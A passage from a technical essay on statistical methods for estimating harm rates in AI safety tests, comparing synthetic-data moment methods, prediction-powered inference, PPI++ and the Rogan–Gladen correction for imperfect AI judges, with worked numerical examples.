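| 0 | 60% | 1.8% | −0.1% | −1.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 11.9% | 19.4% | +7.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 50.0% | 38.8% | −11.2 |

The line is wrong, and it gives a negative harm rate at score 0. But the gaps in the last column, weighted by the shares, sum to zero apart from rounding, both before and after multiplying them by the score. The estimating equation therefore returns the intercept of −4 and the slope of 2 if the generator gets the three shares right.

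If the generator produces scores of 0, 1 and 2 in 50%, 35% and 15% of its records, the gaps no longer cancel, and the equation gives a slope of about 1.8.

### Second-moment alignment

To reduce such errors, Keret and Shojaie first transform the generated covariates X̃ so that their averages, variances and correlations match those of the real data exactly. They find triangular matrices R̃ and R such that R̃′R̃ = X̃′X̃ and R′R = (m/n)X′X, and multiply X̃ by R̃⁻¹R. Multiplying by R̃⁻¹ removes the variances and correlations of the generated covariates, and multiplying by R imposes the real ones, which are known from X′X.

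The alignment also simplifies the estimating equation. Once the second moments match, the average of x̃ⱼx̃ⱼ′b̂ equals X′Xb̂/n, which is just X′y/n. The equation becomes

average over generated records of x̃ⱼμ(x̃ⱼ′β) = X′y/n

Keret and Shojaie describe this simpler equation as a much less efficient alternative. By the algebra above, that can be true only if the covariates are unaligned, since the two equations are the same after exact alignment. All the information about outcomes therefore enters through X′y, so whoever supplied its labels determines what the method estimates.

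Alignment doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the example, it changes the generated scores from 0, 1 and 2 to −0.10, 0.82 and 1.75. Their mean and variance are now right, but the shape of their distribution is still wrong, and the slope is about 2.4 instead of 2.

Matching the second moments would be enough if μ were a straight line. The more μ bends over the range of the data, the more the rest of the distribution matters. A logistic curve is nearly straight around a harm rate of 50% but approximately exponential at very low rates, so rare harms are relatively hard for the generator.

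### The assumptions

The theorem requires five assumptions, in addition to a correct logistic or Poisson model:

1. Extreme covariate values are rare enough. For logistic regression, slightly more than the fourth moment has to be finite, and for Poisson regression the tails have to be about as thin as those of a normal distribution. No covariate may duplicate a combination of the others.
2. Two variance matrices, A₁ and A₂, settle down to fixed values as the samples grow.
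3. The bias of the estimating equation shrinks like 1/√n and is approximately normal around zero.
4. The information matrix, which measures how sharply the data determine the coefficients, approaches the same limit Σ in the real and the generated data.
5. The coefficients lie inside a bounded region.

The result depends mainly on the third assumption, which concerns the average of x(x′b̂ − μ(x′β̂)) over an unlimited number of generated records, with the real-data coefficients β̂ in place of β. This average is exactly zero with the real covariates but not with the generated ones. The assumption requires that √n times the average over generated records behave like a normal variable with mean zero and variance A₂.

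This assumption is much weaker than requiring the whole generated distribution to converge at the root-n rate. The generator can be slow to learn other features of the data as long as it gets these few averages right. But neither the alignment nor the way generators are trained guarantees it. An outsider can't check it with the released data, because the check requires β̂. The data centre could at least calculate the average once and see whether it is small compared with 1/√n. Keret and Shojaie's simulations support the assumption in some settings and suggest a violation in one.

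### Theorem 1 and the bootstrap

Let m grow in proportion to n, with m/n approaching a constant α. Theorem 1 is that √n(β̃ − β) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

V = Σ⁻¹ + Σ⁻¹(A₁/α + A₂)Σ⁻¹

The proof splits the error into β̂ − β, which would remain even with the real records, and β̃ − β̂, which comes from using generated covariates. The first part contributes Σ⁻¹ to the variance. The second part is approximately Σ⁻¹ times the estimating equation evaluated at β̂, whose variation comes from randomly drawing only m generated records, which contributes A₁/α, and from the generator's bias, which contributes A₂. Keret and Shojaie show that these parts are independent in large samples, so their variances add.

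Generating more records increases α, which reduces only the A₁/α term in V. The other terms don't change, and the error of β̃ still shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of real records used to compute the totals.

Estimating V is awkward because A₂ describes how the bias would vary from one original sample to the next, and the outsider doesn't have even one. Keret and Shojaie use a bootstrap, which imitates repeated samples by computer. Each round has four steps:

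1. Draw new values of β and b from their approximate joint normal distribution.
2. Draw new covariate averages and a new covariance matrix. The matrix comes from a Wishart distribution, which describes how the covariance matrix of a normal sample varies.
3. Draw m generated records with replacement and align them with the new averages and covariances.
4. Calculate the left side of the estimating equation with the new coefficients.

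The spread of the results over, say, 1,000 rounds estimates A₁/α + A₂. The procedure never retrains the generator and imitates only changes in the averages and covariances. If retraining on a new sample would also change the generated distribution in other ways, the interval could be too narrow.

### What may be wrong and what may not

The linear working model is deliberately misspecified, and the generated outcomes can be arbitrarily inaccurate. However, Keret and Shojaie assume that the logistic or Poisson model is true, because the estimand is a coefficient in that model. Lin's theorem doesn't need a correct regression model because its estimand is a difference between averages.

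If the real relation has another form, the equation still has a solution, but that solution describes the logistic curve that best fits one population of transcripts, and it may change with the mix of prompts. The formula for V also fails in general, because Σ⁻¹ is the variance of β̂ only if the model is right. A sandwich formula would have to replace it.

In ordinary linear regression, the generated records add nothing because the totals already determine the coefficients and, for 0-or-1 labels, the usual standard errors. Sandwich standard errors for the coefficients would generally need additional totals of products of three and four variables.

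An evaluator who wants a harm rate doesn't need generated records either, since the totals include the number of harmful transcripts. Even a logistic regression can be fitted without them if its only covariate is a 0-or-1 judge label, since the totals then include the number of harmful and harmless transcripts for each label. The method becomes useful when someone without access to the transcripts wants to know, for instance, how the odds of harm change with conversation length.

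The outsider can study only the variables in the totals. If the data centre includes prompt length and language but not their product, the outsider can't test whether length matters more in one language than in another. The totals also carry some privacy risk. They don't reveal individual records when n is much larger than the number of variables, but publishing them before and after adding one transcript reveals that transcript's covariates and label.

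### Reference labels or judge labels in X′y

Keret and Shojaie write about privacy and don't discuss AI judges. Applying their method to safety tests is an extension, and the derivation below is not in their paper.

Suppose first that the totals come from the human-read sample and that y is the reference label. The judge label can be one of the covariates, and its mistakes do not invalidate the inference when it is used this way. If the assumptions hold, the estimate has root-n error, where n is the number of transcripts that people have read (400 in the running example). For a logistic model with only an intercept, the standard error of the log-odds of harm is 1/√(400 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.36, and generating more records cannot reduce it. A 95% interval runs from about half to about twice the estimated odds.

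Rare harms cause another difficulty. The judge in the example misses one harmful transcript in ten, so harmful transcripts that it passes make up 0.2% of all cases. The chance that a sample of 400 contains none of these is 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 45%. In such a sample the judge flags every harmful transcript, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the judge label's coefficient is infinite. The theorem is a large-sample result, so it gives little protection here.

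Now suppose that the totals come from the 10,000 transcripts of the judged pool, with the judge label z in place of y. Write z = y + e, so that e is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct verdict. Then

X′z/N = X′y/N + X′e/N

In a large sample the estimating equation has the same solution for both kinds of label only if the last term approaches zero. Because the left side of the equation rises strictly with β, two different values on the right can't lead to the same coefficients. The judge's errors therefore have to meet two conditions:

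- The average of e is zero, so false alarms and missed cases are equally common.
- e is uncorrelated with every covariate in the model.

If the conditions fail, the coefficients shift by approximately Σ⁻¹ times the average of xe. The estimates use 10,000 transcripts instead of 400 and still converge at a root-N rate, but to the wrong values.

The first condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. With a harm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, missed cases make up 0.2% of transcripts. False alarms have to be equally rare, which requires a specificity of about 99.8%, but the judge in the example has a specificity of 97%.

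Errors that cancel overall can still distort a comparison. Suppose half of the conversations are long and half are short, and 10% of each kind are harmful. If the judge flags 12% of the long ones and 8% of the short ones, its average error is zero, but a logistic regression on its labels gives an estimate of the odds of harm that is 57% higher for long conversations.

A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere can fail the second condition too. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% for one type of prompt and 10% for another, an odds ratio of 5.4. The judge from the running example flags 4.74% and 11.7%, an odds ratio of 2.7. Its average error is 2.74 percentage points for the first type and 1.7 for the second, because the safer type has more chances for false alarms and fewer for missed cases.

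Evaluators could calculate X′e if they had reference labels for the transcripts. Without any reference labels, the judge's totals are compatible with many values of β.

### Real and generated records in one set of equations

Another approach uses generated outcomes, but not to define the estimand. In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) consider a small set of texts with human labels and a large set without them. A language model labels all the real texts, and also writes and labels a new text for each one.

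They combine these sources by the generalized method of moments. A moment condition is an expression whose average is zero when its parameter has the right value. For a harm rate θ the expression is y − θ. Let z be the judge label of a real transcript and w the AI-assigned label of the generated transcript that belongs to it. Applied to a harm rate, the method has five expressions:

| Expression | Averaged over |
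|---|---|
| y − θ | human-read transcripts |
| z − η₁ | human-read transcripts |
| w − η₂ | human-read transcripts |
| z − η₁ | all transcripts |
| w − η₂ | all transcripts |

The extra parameters η₁ and η₂ are the average judge label and the average label of the generated transcripts. Their values can be unknown and can differ from θ.

With five expressions and three parameters, there are usually no parameter values that make every average zero. The method instead minimizes a weighted sum of the averages' squares and products. In the first step, all five expressions have equal weight, and the AI labels do not affect the estimate of θ. In the second step, the weights are the inverse of the expressions' estimated covariance matrix, and the AI labels can then affect the estimate if they are correlated with y.

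For a harm rate the algebra reduces, in large samples, to a familiar formula:

estimated rate = ȳ_read − q₁(z̄_read − z̄_all) − q₂(w̄_read − w̄_all)

The subscripts denote averages over the human-read sample and over all transcripts, and q₁ and q₂ are the least-squares slopes of y on z and w. This is the regression estimator for leaves, with two covariates instead of one.

### How the generated texts pair with real ones

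The formula also shows why each generated text must be paired with a real one. If the analyst asked the model for 10,000 transcripts without pairing them, their labels would be unrelated to the reference labels of particular real transcripts, so the slope q₂ would be close to zero and the generated data would have almost no effect. Byun and colleagues therefore put one real text and its covariate into each prompt as an example and ask for a new text of the same kind. The new text resembles the real one, so the two labels tend to agree.

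The possible gain depends on the strength of this relation. If w is the only AI label and has a correlation of 0.3 with y, it can reduce the variance by at most 0.3², or 9%, about the same reduction as reading 440 transcripts instead of 400. When the judge label is already in the formula, the generated text can reduce the variance further only by explaining variation in y that the judge label does not.

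The pairing could cause bias because the prompt contains the true covariate for texts with human labels and the model's predicted covariate for the others. If the predictions are often wrong, the two groups of generated texts may differ systematically, in which case w̄_read − w̄_all doesn't average to zero. If it averages one percentage point and q₂ is 0.3, the estimated harm rate is off by 0.3 points, which is a lot when the true rate is 2%. Byun and colleagues assume in their proof that the generated records in both groups are identically distributed. Analysts can make this true by using the predicted covariate in every prompt.

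### The guarantee

Under standard regularity conditions, the estimate is consistent and approximately normal in large samples, even if the generated texts are poor. Its asymptotic variance is lower than with the human-labelled data alone if the AI labels carry information about the real ones, and the same if they carry none. These results require the human-labelled texts to be a random sample from the same population as the other texts.

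Byun and colleagues state the convergence rate in terms of the total number of texts, but texts without human labels count for less than those with them, because θ appears only in the expression for human-read transcripts. With 400 of those and unlimited AI-judged transcripts, the part of y that the AI labels can't predict still has an error proportional to 1/√400. Adding texts without human labels reduces only the error from the part that the AI labels can predict.

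The guarantee also holds only for large samples, and Byun and colleagues warn that intervals may be too narrow when human labels are very scarce. They tested the method on four social-science text tasks, and the results appear with the other tests on human-labelled data.

### Generated labels, prompts and transcripts

In safety testing, "AI-generated data" can mean a verdict, a prompt or an entire transcript, and these raise different problems.

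A generated label is the label assigned by the AI judge. The tested model actually produced the behaviour being labelled, and people can check the label by reading the transcript.

When an AI generates the prompt, the tested model still writes the response, so the behaviour is real and people can give it a reference label. By labelling a random sample of these responses, they can estimate the harm rate with root-n error for the population of prompts that this generator produces, but not for the requests that real users send.

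In a wholly simulated transcript, an AI generator also writes the response, so a person's label of "harmful" describes the generator's behavior and gives no direct evidence about the tested model. The transcript therefore can't supply the outcome, but it can supply covariates for Keret and Shojaie's equation or be paired with a correlated real transcript in Byun and colleagues' method.

Some tests fall between these categories, such as OpenAI's test on past coding tasks, which uses simulated tool replies. People could read a random sample of the final turns to estimate how often the model misbehaves with simulated tools. Finding out whether it does the same with real tools would require running at least part of the test with them.

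## Theory: correcting judge labels with a human-read sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine many biased judge labels with a few unbiased reference labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average over a large pool and subtracts the judge's average error, which the analyst measures on the human-read sample.

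### The basic correction

With y for the reference label and z for the judge label, as before, the PPI estimate of the harm rate is

PPI estimate = z̄_pool − (z̄_read − ȳ_read)

The judge flags a share z̄_pool of the judged pool and a share z̄_read of the human-read sample. The readers find a share ȳ_read of that sample harmful.

Suppose the readers in the running example find 6 harmful transcripts among their 400, slightly fewer than the expected 8. The judge flags 5 of those 6 and 10 harmless ones, 15 in total. It also flags 474 of the 10,000 other transcripts in the judged pool. Its average error in the sample is its flag rate minus the readers' harm rate, 3.75% − 1.50% = 2.25 percentage points. The PPI estimate subtracts this error from the judge's flag rate in the pool, which gives 4.74% − 2.25% = 2.49%.

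If both sets are random draws from one population, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. z̄_pool and z̄_read then have the same expected value, 4.74%, so they cancel on average and leave the expected value of ȳ_read, which is the true rate of 2%.

Its precision does depend on the judge. With separate pools the two parts of the estimate are independent, so their variances add:

variance = var(y − z)/n + var(z)/N

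In the running example, var(y − z) is 0.0306 and var(z) is 0.0452. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.0306/400 + 0.0452/10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.90 percentage points. The standard error from the 400 human labels alone is 0.70 points, so adding 10,000 judge labels in this way makes the estimate less precise.

The false alarms cause this. A sample of 400 contains about 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 from sample to sample. The number of harmful transcripts has a standard deviation of only about 2.8, so the correction replaces a smaller source of noise with a larger one.

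### The optimal weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the judge contributes:

estimate = ȳ_read + λ(z̄_pool − z̄_read)

A weight of 0 gives the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the basic PPI estimate. This is the regression estimator from the leaf example, with λ as the slope, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

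var(y)/n − 2λ cov(y, z)/n + λ² var(z)(1/n + 1/N)

As a function of λ this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

λ* = cov(y, z) / [(1 + n/N) var(z)]

At that weight the variance is

(var(y)/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. In the running example the covariance is 0.0171, the correlation is 0.57 and the optimal weight is 0.36. The table applies three weights to the sample with 6 harmful transcripts. The standard errors are the theoretical values for the whole example, not estimates from this one sample.

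| Method | Weight | Estimate from this sample | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.50% | 0.70 |
| Optimal weight | 0.36 | 1.86% | 0.58 |
| Untuned PPI | 1 | 2.49% | 0.90 |

The judge flagged a smaller share of transcripts in the sample (3.75%) than in the pool (4.74%), which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few harmful ones. The weight determines only how far to raise the estimate in response.

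The variance is a parabola in the weight, with its minimum at λ*, so a weight of 2λ* gives the same variance as a weight of 0. Untuned PPI, which has a weight of 1, therefore beats the human labels alone only if λ* is above one half. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula that implies the same condition. For a yes/no judge label and a large pool, λ* is roughly the harm rate among flagged transcripts minus the harm rate among passed ones, here 38% minus 0.2%. As a rule of thumb, untuned PPI helps only when more than half of the judge's flags are right. With a harm rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, this requires a specificity of about 98.3%.

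*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) derives both versions from a linear working model. Basic PPI corresponds to y = β₀ + z + error, where the analyst estimates the intercept and fixes the slope at 1. For a safety judge, this assumes that a flag raises the chance of harm by 100 percentage points. PPI++ corresponds to y = β₀ + β₁z + error, where the analyst estimates the slope too. Lee and Kim prove that a misspecified predictor in basic PPI affects only the precision and leaves the estimate consistent. The same holds for a fixed slope other than 1, by the argument about leaves.

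### Relation to survey sampling

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares these formulas with those used in survey statistics. The PPI formula for a mean is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues studied in 1976, with the judge label as the prediction. PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator, with λ in place of the regression slope.

The only difference is the factor 1 + n/N in the optimal weight. Survey statisticians usually have predictions for the whole population, so they know the average prediction exactly. In PPI the pool is itself a sample, so the optimal weight is slightly smaller to account for the pool's random error. The factor also disappears if the evaluators draw the human-read sample from the judged pool. Lee and Kim's variance formula for that design gives a standard error of 0.87 for untuned PPI in the running example, while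 the standard error for tuned PPI stays at 0.58.

Mozer complains that the PPI literature doesn't fully acknowledge these origins. The complaint is a little unfair to the first PPI paper, which names the difference estimator. It is fairer to the PPI++ paper, which describes survey methods as limited to simple estimands and says they don't use machine learning, although Breidt and Opsomer had reviewed survey estimators based on neural networks six years earlier.

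PPI does add something for estimands other than means. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a recipe for any quantity that minimizes an average convex loss, which includes medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Such a quantity solves an equation in which some average equals zero. The analyst calculates that average from the judge labels in the pool, then corrects it with the difference that the reference labels make in the human-read sample. For a logistic regression of harm on covariates x, the equation becomes

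average over the pool of x(z − μ(x′β)) − average over the human-read sample of x(z − y) = 0

The second average estimates the term X′e/N, which shifted the coefficients when judge labels replaced reference labels in Keret and Shojaie's totals. PPI uses the human-read sample to remove that shift. The original PPI method tested every candidate value of β separately, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ replaced the tests with an ordinary point estimate and standard error.

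PPI also treats the predictor as a black box. Survey statisticians usually fit a working model to recorded variables such as age or region, whereas an AI judge labels the raw transcript, and the analyst needs no formula for how it does so. Mozer sees a drawback in this, because an explicit model makes it easier to find where and why the predictions are wrong.

### What the correction assumes

Song and colleagues list three core assumptions, and each has a counterpart in safety testing.

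The human-read sample and the judged pool must come from the same population. If people read only suspicious transcripts, the average correction from those transcripts doesn't apply to the rest of the pool without adjustment. For the same reason, comparing two models requires a separate correction for each.

The judge must not depend on the human-read sample. Evaluators would be doing what Song and colleagues call double-dipping if they rewrote the judge's instructions until it agreed with the readers on those 400 transcripts and then measured its errors on the same 400. The measured errors would be smaller than the errors in the pool, and the intervals would be too narrow.

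Finally, every transcript needs a prediction, but AI judges sometimes refuse or return an unreadable answer. Evaluators can handle this with a fixed rule, such as counting every missing verdict as a flag, as long as they apply it to both sets. A bad rule reduces precision but doesn't cause bias. Dropping those transcripts from the pool would change the population.

### The floor

As the judged pool grows, the 1/N term vanishes and the variance of the tuned estimate approaches (1 − ρ²) var(y)/n. Only more human reading can reduce the variance further.

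| Transcripts in the judged pool | Untuned PPI: standard error (points) | Optimal weight: standard error (points) | Number of human labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 523 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 585 |
| 100,000 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 595 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 0.57 | 596 |

Judging 10,000 transcripts improves the estimate as much as reading 185 more. Judging any number beyond that is worth at most another 11.

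### The totals that are enough

Nothing in the tuned estimate requires individual transcripts. For yes/no labels, the analyst can calculate the estimate and its standard error from six counts:

- in the human-read sample, the number of transcripts (400), harmful ones (6), flagged ones (15), and those both harmful and flagged (5)
- in the judged pool, the number of transcripts (10,000) and flagged ones (474)

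Only the fourth count links the two kinds of label, and it determines the covariance. These numbers give an estimated weight of 0.32, harm rate of 1.81% and standard error of 0.53 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 2.8%, compared with 0.3% to 2.7% from the human labels alone.

For a simple harm rate, a misspecified linear working model with summary statistics from real transcripts can therefore give root-n inference, provided that the statistics include reference labels from a random sample. Here n is the number of transcripts that people have read.

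### The protocol of Miao and Lu

Miao and Lu (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Machine-Learning-Assisted Inference*, extend the idea from counts to the results of almost any standard analysis. In their protocol the analyst first has the judge label every transcript in both sets, then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the analysis on the human-read sample with the reference labels. Call the result θ̂.
2. Run it on the same sample with the judge labels. Call the result η̂_read.
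3. Run it on the judged pool with the judge labels. Call the result η̂_pool.
4. Resample the human-read transcripts many times and repeat the first two analyses, to estimate the covariance between θ̂ and η̂_read.
5. Combine the results as θ̂ + ω(η̂_pool − η̂_read), where ω = cov(θ̂, η̂_read) / [var(η̂_read) + var(η̂_pool)].

When the analysis is a simple average, this is PPI++. When it is a logistic regression, the judge labels may pull both η̂_read and η̂_pool far from the true coefficients. But the distortion is the same in both, so their difference still averages to about zero in large samples.

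Miao and Lu prove that the combined estimate is consistent and approximately normal, with a large-sample variance no greater than that of θ̂. They assume that the two sets come independently from one population and that the original analysis gives an approximately normal estimate. They also provide a version with extra covariance terms for sets that overlap. With several coefficients, ω is a matrix, so information about one coefficient can improve the estimate of another. PPI++ uses a single weight for all coefficients and can at best match this method's precision in large samples.

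The last step uses only results and variances, so two organisations can use the protocol without exchanging transcripts. A government institute could read 400 transcripts while the developer keeps the other 10,000. Both would have to use the same judge, with the same instructions and model version. Mozer warns that providers often update language models without notice, in which case the judge's errors in one set no longer represent those in the other.

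Unlike Keret and Shojaie's method, the protocol doesn't rely on generated covariates, but the analyst must ask whoever holds the transcripts to run each new analysis.

Miao and Lu also suggest comparing η̂_read with η̂_pool to check whether the populations differ, and they advise caution if the p-value is below 0.1. In the example, the flag rates differ by 0.99 points, about one standard error, and the p-value is 0.31. The check can detect only differences that change the judge's results. If the pool contains a new type of attack that the judge misses, the flag rates may agree even though the correction is wrong.

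### The factor-of-two bound

How much reading can a judge save at best? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the saving as the variance from human labels alone divided by the variance of the corrected estimate. A factor of 2 means that each human label does the work of two. For the optimally weighted PPI estimate, the factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

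They also prove that no unbiased estimator can do better if it has only yes/no labels, a random human-read sample and a judged pool. The limit in the running example is 1.49.

Their main theorem concerns frontier models, which may be more capable than their judges. If the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model receives a score of 1, then ρ² is at most one half. The factor therefore can't exceed 2, however large the pool is.

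Dorner and colleagues include safety benchmarks, where a score of 1 means a safe response. The condition is then that the judge errs at least as often as the model misbehaves. In the running example, the judge errs on 3.14% of transcripts and the model misbehaves on 2%, so the bound applies.

To see why, suppose a judge close to the bound catches every harmful transcript but raises an equal number of false alarms. It flags 4% of the transcripts, and half of those are harmful. Its squared correlation with the reference label is 0.49, and the factor is 1.96.

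The original motivation fits safety judging less well. Dorner and colleagues have in mind tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform, so that a judge weaker than the tested model makes more mistakes. Recognizing a harmful answer and refusing to give one are different abilities, and a very capable judge can still meet the condition simply because harm is rare. The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and the specificity at 97% and changes only the harm rate:

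| True harm rate | Share of transcripts on which the judge errs | Does the factor-of-two bound apply? | Best possible value of 400 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0% | Yes | 451 |
| 2% | 3.1% | Yes | 596 |
| 10% | 3.7% | No | 1,174 |
| 30% | 5.1% | No | 1,742 |

The same judge saves a lot of work in a test built from strong attacks but little in a test of ordinary traffic. If the true rate of severe misbehaviour in OpenAI's coding test were the published 0.063%, the bound would apply to its monitor unless the monitor erred on fewer than about one turn in 1,600. For a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the tested model, with ε below 1, Dorner and colleagues derive a looser limit on PPI, a factor of at most 2/ε.

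High agreement with the readers doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the amount of human reading needed. If the harm rate is 2%, a judge that flags 2% of transcripts at random agrees with the reference labels 96% of the time, and its average error is zero. Its labels still don't improve the estimate, because they are uncorrelated with harm. The analyst can't use the zero average error without first verifying it, which takes as much reading as estimating the harm rate directly.

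The bound can sometimes be avoided. A judge that gives a probability or a severity score conveys more than a yes/no verdict. In an experiment on multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that using probabilities consistently increased the saving, although it stayed below 2 when the tested model was stronger than the judge. The saving can also exceed 2 when the judge is specialized in a task easier than the tested one. Sampling transcripts for human review with unequal probabilities may help too. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates from elsewhere also has information that the theorem leaves out.

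### The cost of estimating the weight

The PPI++ paper claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This is a large-sample result, but in practice the analyst estimates λ from the same few human labels that the judge's labels are supposed to supplement.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what this costs. If both labels followed a normal distribution and the pool were unlimited, PPI++ would beat the human labels alone only when the correlation between the two labels, ignoring its sign, exceeded

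1/√(n − 2)

That threshold is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.05 for 400. If the judge is useless, the ideal weight is zero, but the estimated weight is never exactly zero, and the difference adds noise.

As with the fitted slope in the leaf example, estimating the weight and the rate from the same labels also causes bias unless the data are normal. Cross-fitting between two halves of the human-read sample removes the bias but raises the threshold for normal data to 1/√(n/2 − 2), because each weight is estimated from only half the labels.

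Mani and colleagues recommend the normal case as a rule of thumb, but it is far too optimistic for rare harms. With the running example's correlation of 0.57, the rule implies that cross-fitted PPI++ beats using the human labels alone from about 11 human-read transcripts. Under their exact formula, which holds for any distribution, the break-even point is about 140. The covariance estimate depends almost entirely on transcripts that are both harmful and flagged, and a sample of 140 contains between two and three of these on average. With 400 human-read transcripts and an unlimited pool, cross-fitting gives a standard error of 0.62 points, compared with 0.70 from the human labels alone, but it loses about a third of the variance reduction that the ideal weight would bring.

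Without cross-fitting, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of −0.09 points at n = 400 and −0.34 points, a sixth of the true rate, at n = 100. They also show that the usual variance estimate without cross-fitting is always smaller than the one for human labels alone, even when the actual error is larger, which makes intervals too narrow in small samples.

The bias arises partly because their version divides the covariance from the sample by the variance of the judge labels in the pool. With a yes/no judge, an analyst can divide by the variance in the sample instead. The estimate then becomes a weighted average of two harm rates:

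(share flagged in the pool) × (harm rate among flagged transcripts in the sample) + (share passed in the pool) × (harm rate among passed transcripts in the sample)

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and Mozer recommends that PPI users adopt it. With an unlimited pool, it is unbiased whenever the sample contains both flagged and passed transcripts. In the running example, its standard error is 0.59 points, close to the ideal 0.57, and the analyst doesn't have to split the sample. The optimal weight changes when transcripts come in clusters, such as several responses to one prompt. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives that weight from the covariance and variance between clusters.

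## Theory: correcting with the judge's error rates

PPI subtracts the judge's average error. If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can use another correction, which works even when the human-read transcripts come from a test with a different harm rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

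### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The correction reverses the earlier formula for the judge's expected flag rate, p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity). Solving it for the harm rate θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example this is (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02, the true rate.

Evaluators usually have to estimate the error rates from a human-read sample. In the earlier sample of 400, the judge flagged 5 of the 6 harmful transcripts and 10 of the 394 harmless ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 83.3% and its estimated specificity 97.5%. With 474 flags among the 10,000 transcripts in the judged pool, the formula gives a harm rate of 2.7%. Untuned PPI gave 2.49% and tuned PPI gave 1.81% from the same counts.

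The estimate is negative if the judge flags a smaller share of the pool's transcripts than its estimated false-alarm rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing although people confirmed 23 defects. Here p = 0, so the formula can't give a positive rate, whatever the judge's specificity.

Very rare flags cause almost the same difficulty. One false alarm per 1,600 harmless turns could explain all the flags from OpenAI's monitor. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is lower than that, people would have to read about 4,800 harmless turns without finding a false alarm.

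### The standard error

The estimate depends on three estimated rates. The delta method treats the formula as a straight line near the true values, so each rate contributes its own variance times a squared slope. With m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless transcripts in the human-read sample, Lee and colleagues obtain

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

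In the running example, with 8 harmful and 392 harmless transcripts, the standard error is 1.03 percentage points, compared with 0.70 from the human labels alone. About 89% of the variance comes from the specificity term, because most transcripts are harmless and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them.

Only the first term depends on the size of the judged pool, so an unlimited pool would reduce the standard error from 1.03 to just 1.00 points. If evaluators knew both error rates exactly, the other terms would vanish. The standard error would then be 0.24 points with the current 10,000 judged transcripts, and it would shrink as the judge labelled more. But evaluators have to estimate the error rates from reference labels.

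The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the difference between the judge's flag rates for harmful and harmless transcripts. As J approaches zero, the flag rate says less and less about harm, and the standard error grows roughly like 1/J. The table keeps the specificity at 97% and lowers the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Sensitivity + specificity | Rogan–Gladen: standard error (points) | Tuned PPI: standard error (points) |
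|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.87 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 1.99 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 12.7 | 0.70 |

Tuned PPI gives a poor judge almost no weight and falls back on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such fallback.

The variance formula also needs adjusting in small samples. In about 45% of samples like the example, the judge misses no harmful transcript. The estimated sensitivity is then 100%, and the last term of the variance is zero, as if the evaluators knew the sensitivity exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval that adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group. For the sample above, this interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%, compared with 0.8% to 2.8% for tuned PPI.

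Correcting the bias can leave the estimate very uncertain. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's labels gave a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction beats spending the same reading effort on a simple human estimate. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity q and an unlimited pool, the condition in large samples is

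θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

At a harm rate of 50%, q has to be at least 85.4%. At 2% it has to be at least 98.1%.

### Efficiency compared with PPI

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the large-sample variances of these methods when the human-read sample is a random draw from the same population as the judged pool. With yes/no labels, no method has a lower variance than tuned PPI, as Dorner and colleagues also found. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the harm rate and error rates that make the observed counts most probable, has the same variance as tuned PPI. Untuned PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest unless the judge is perfect. In the running example, the standard errors are 0.58 points for tuned PPI, 0.90 for untuned PPI and 1.03 for Rogan–Gladen.

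The weights from PPI++ explain this order. If the same human-read sample supplies the error rates, some algebra turns the Rogan–Gladen estimate into

ȳ_read + (1/J) × (z̄_pool − z̄_read)

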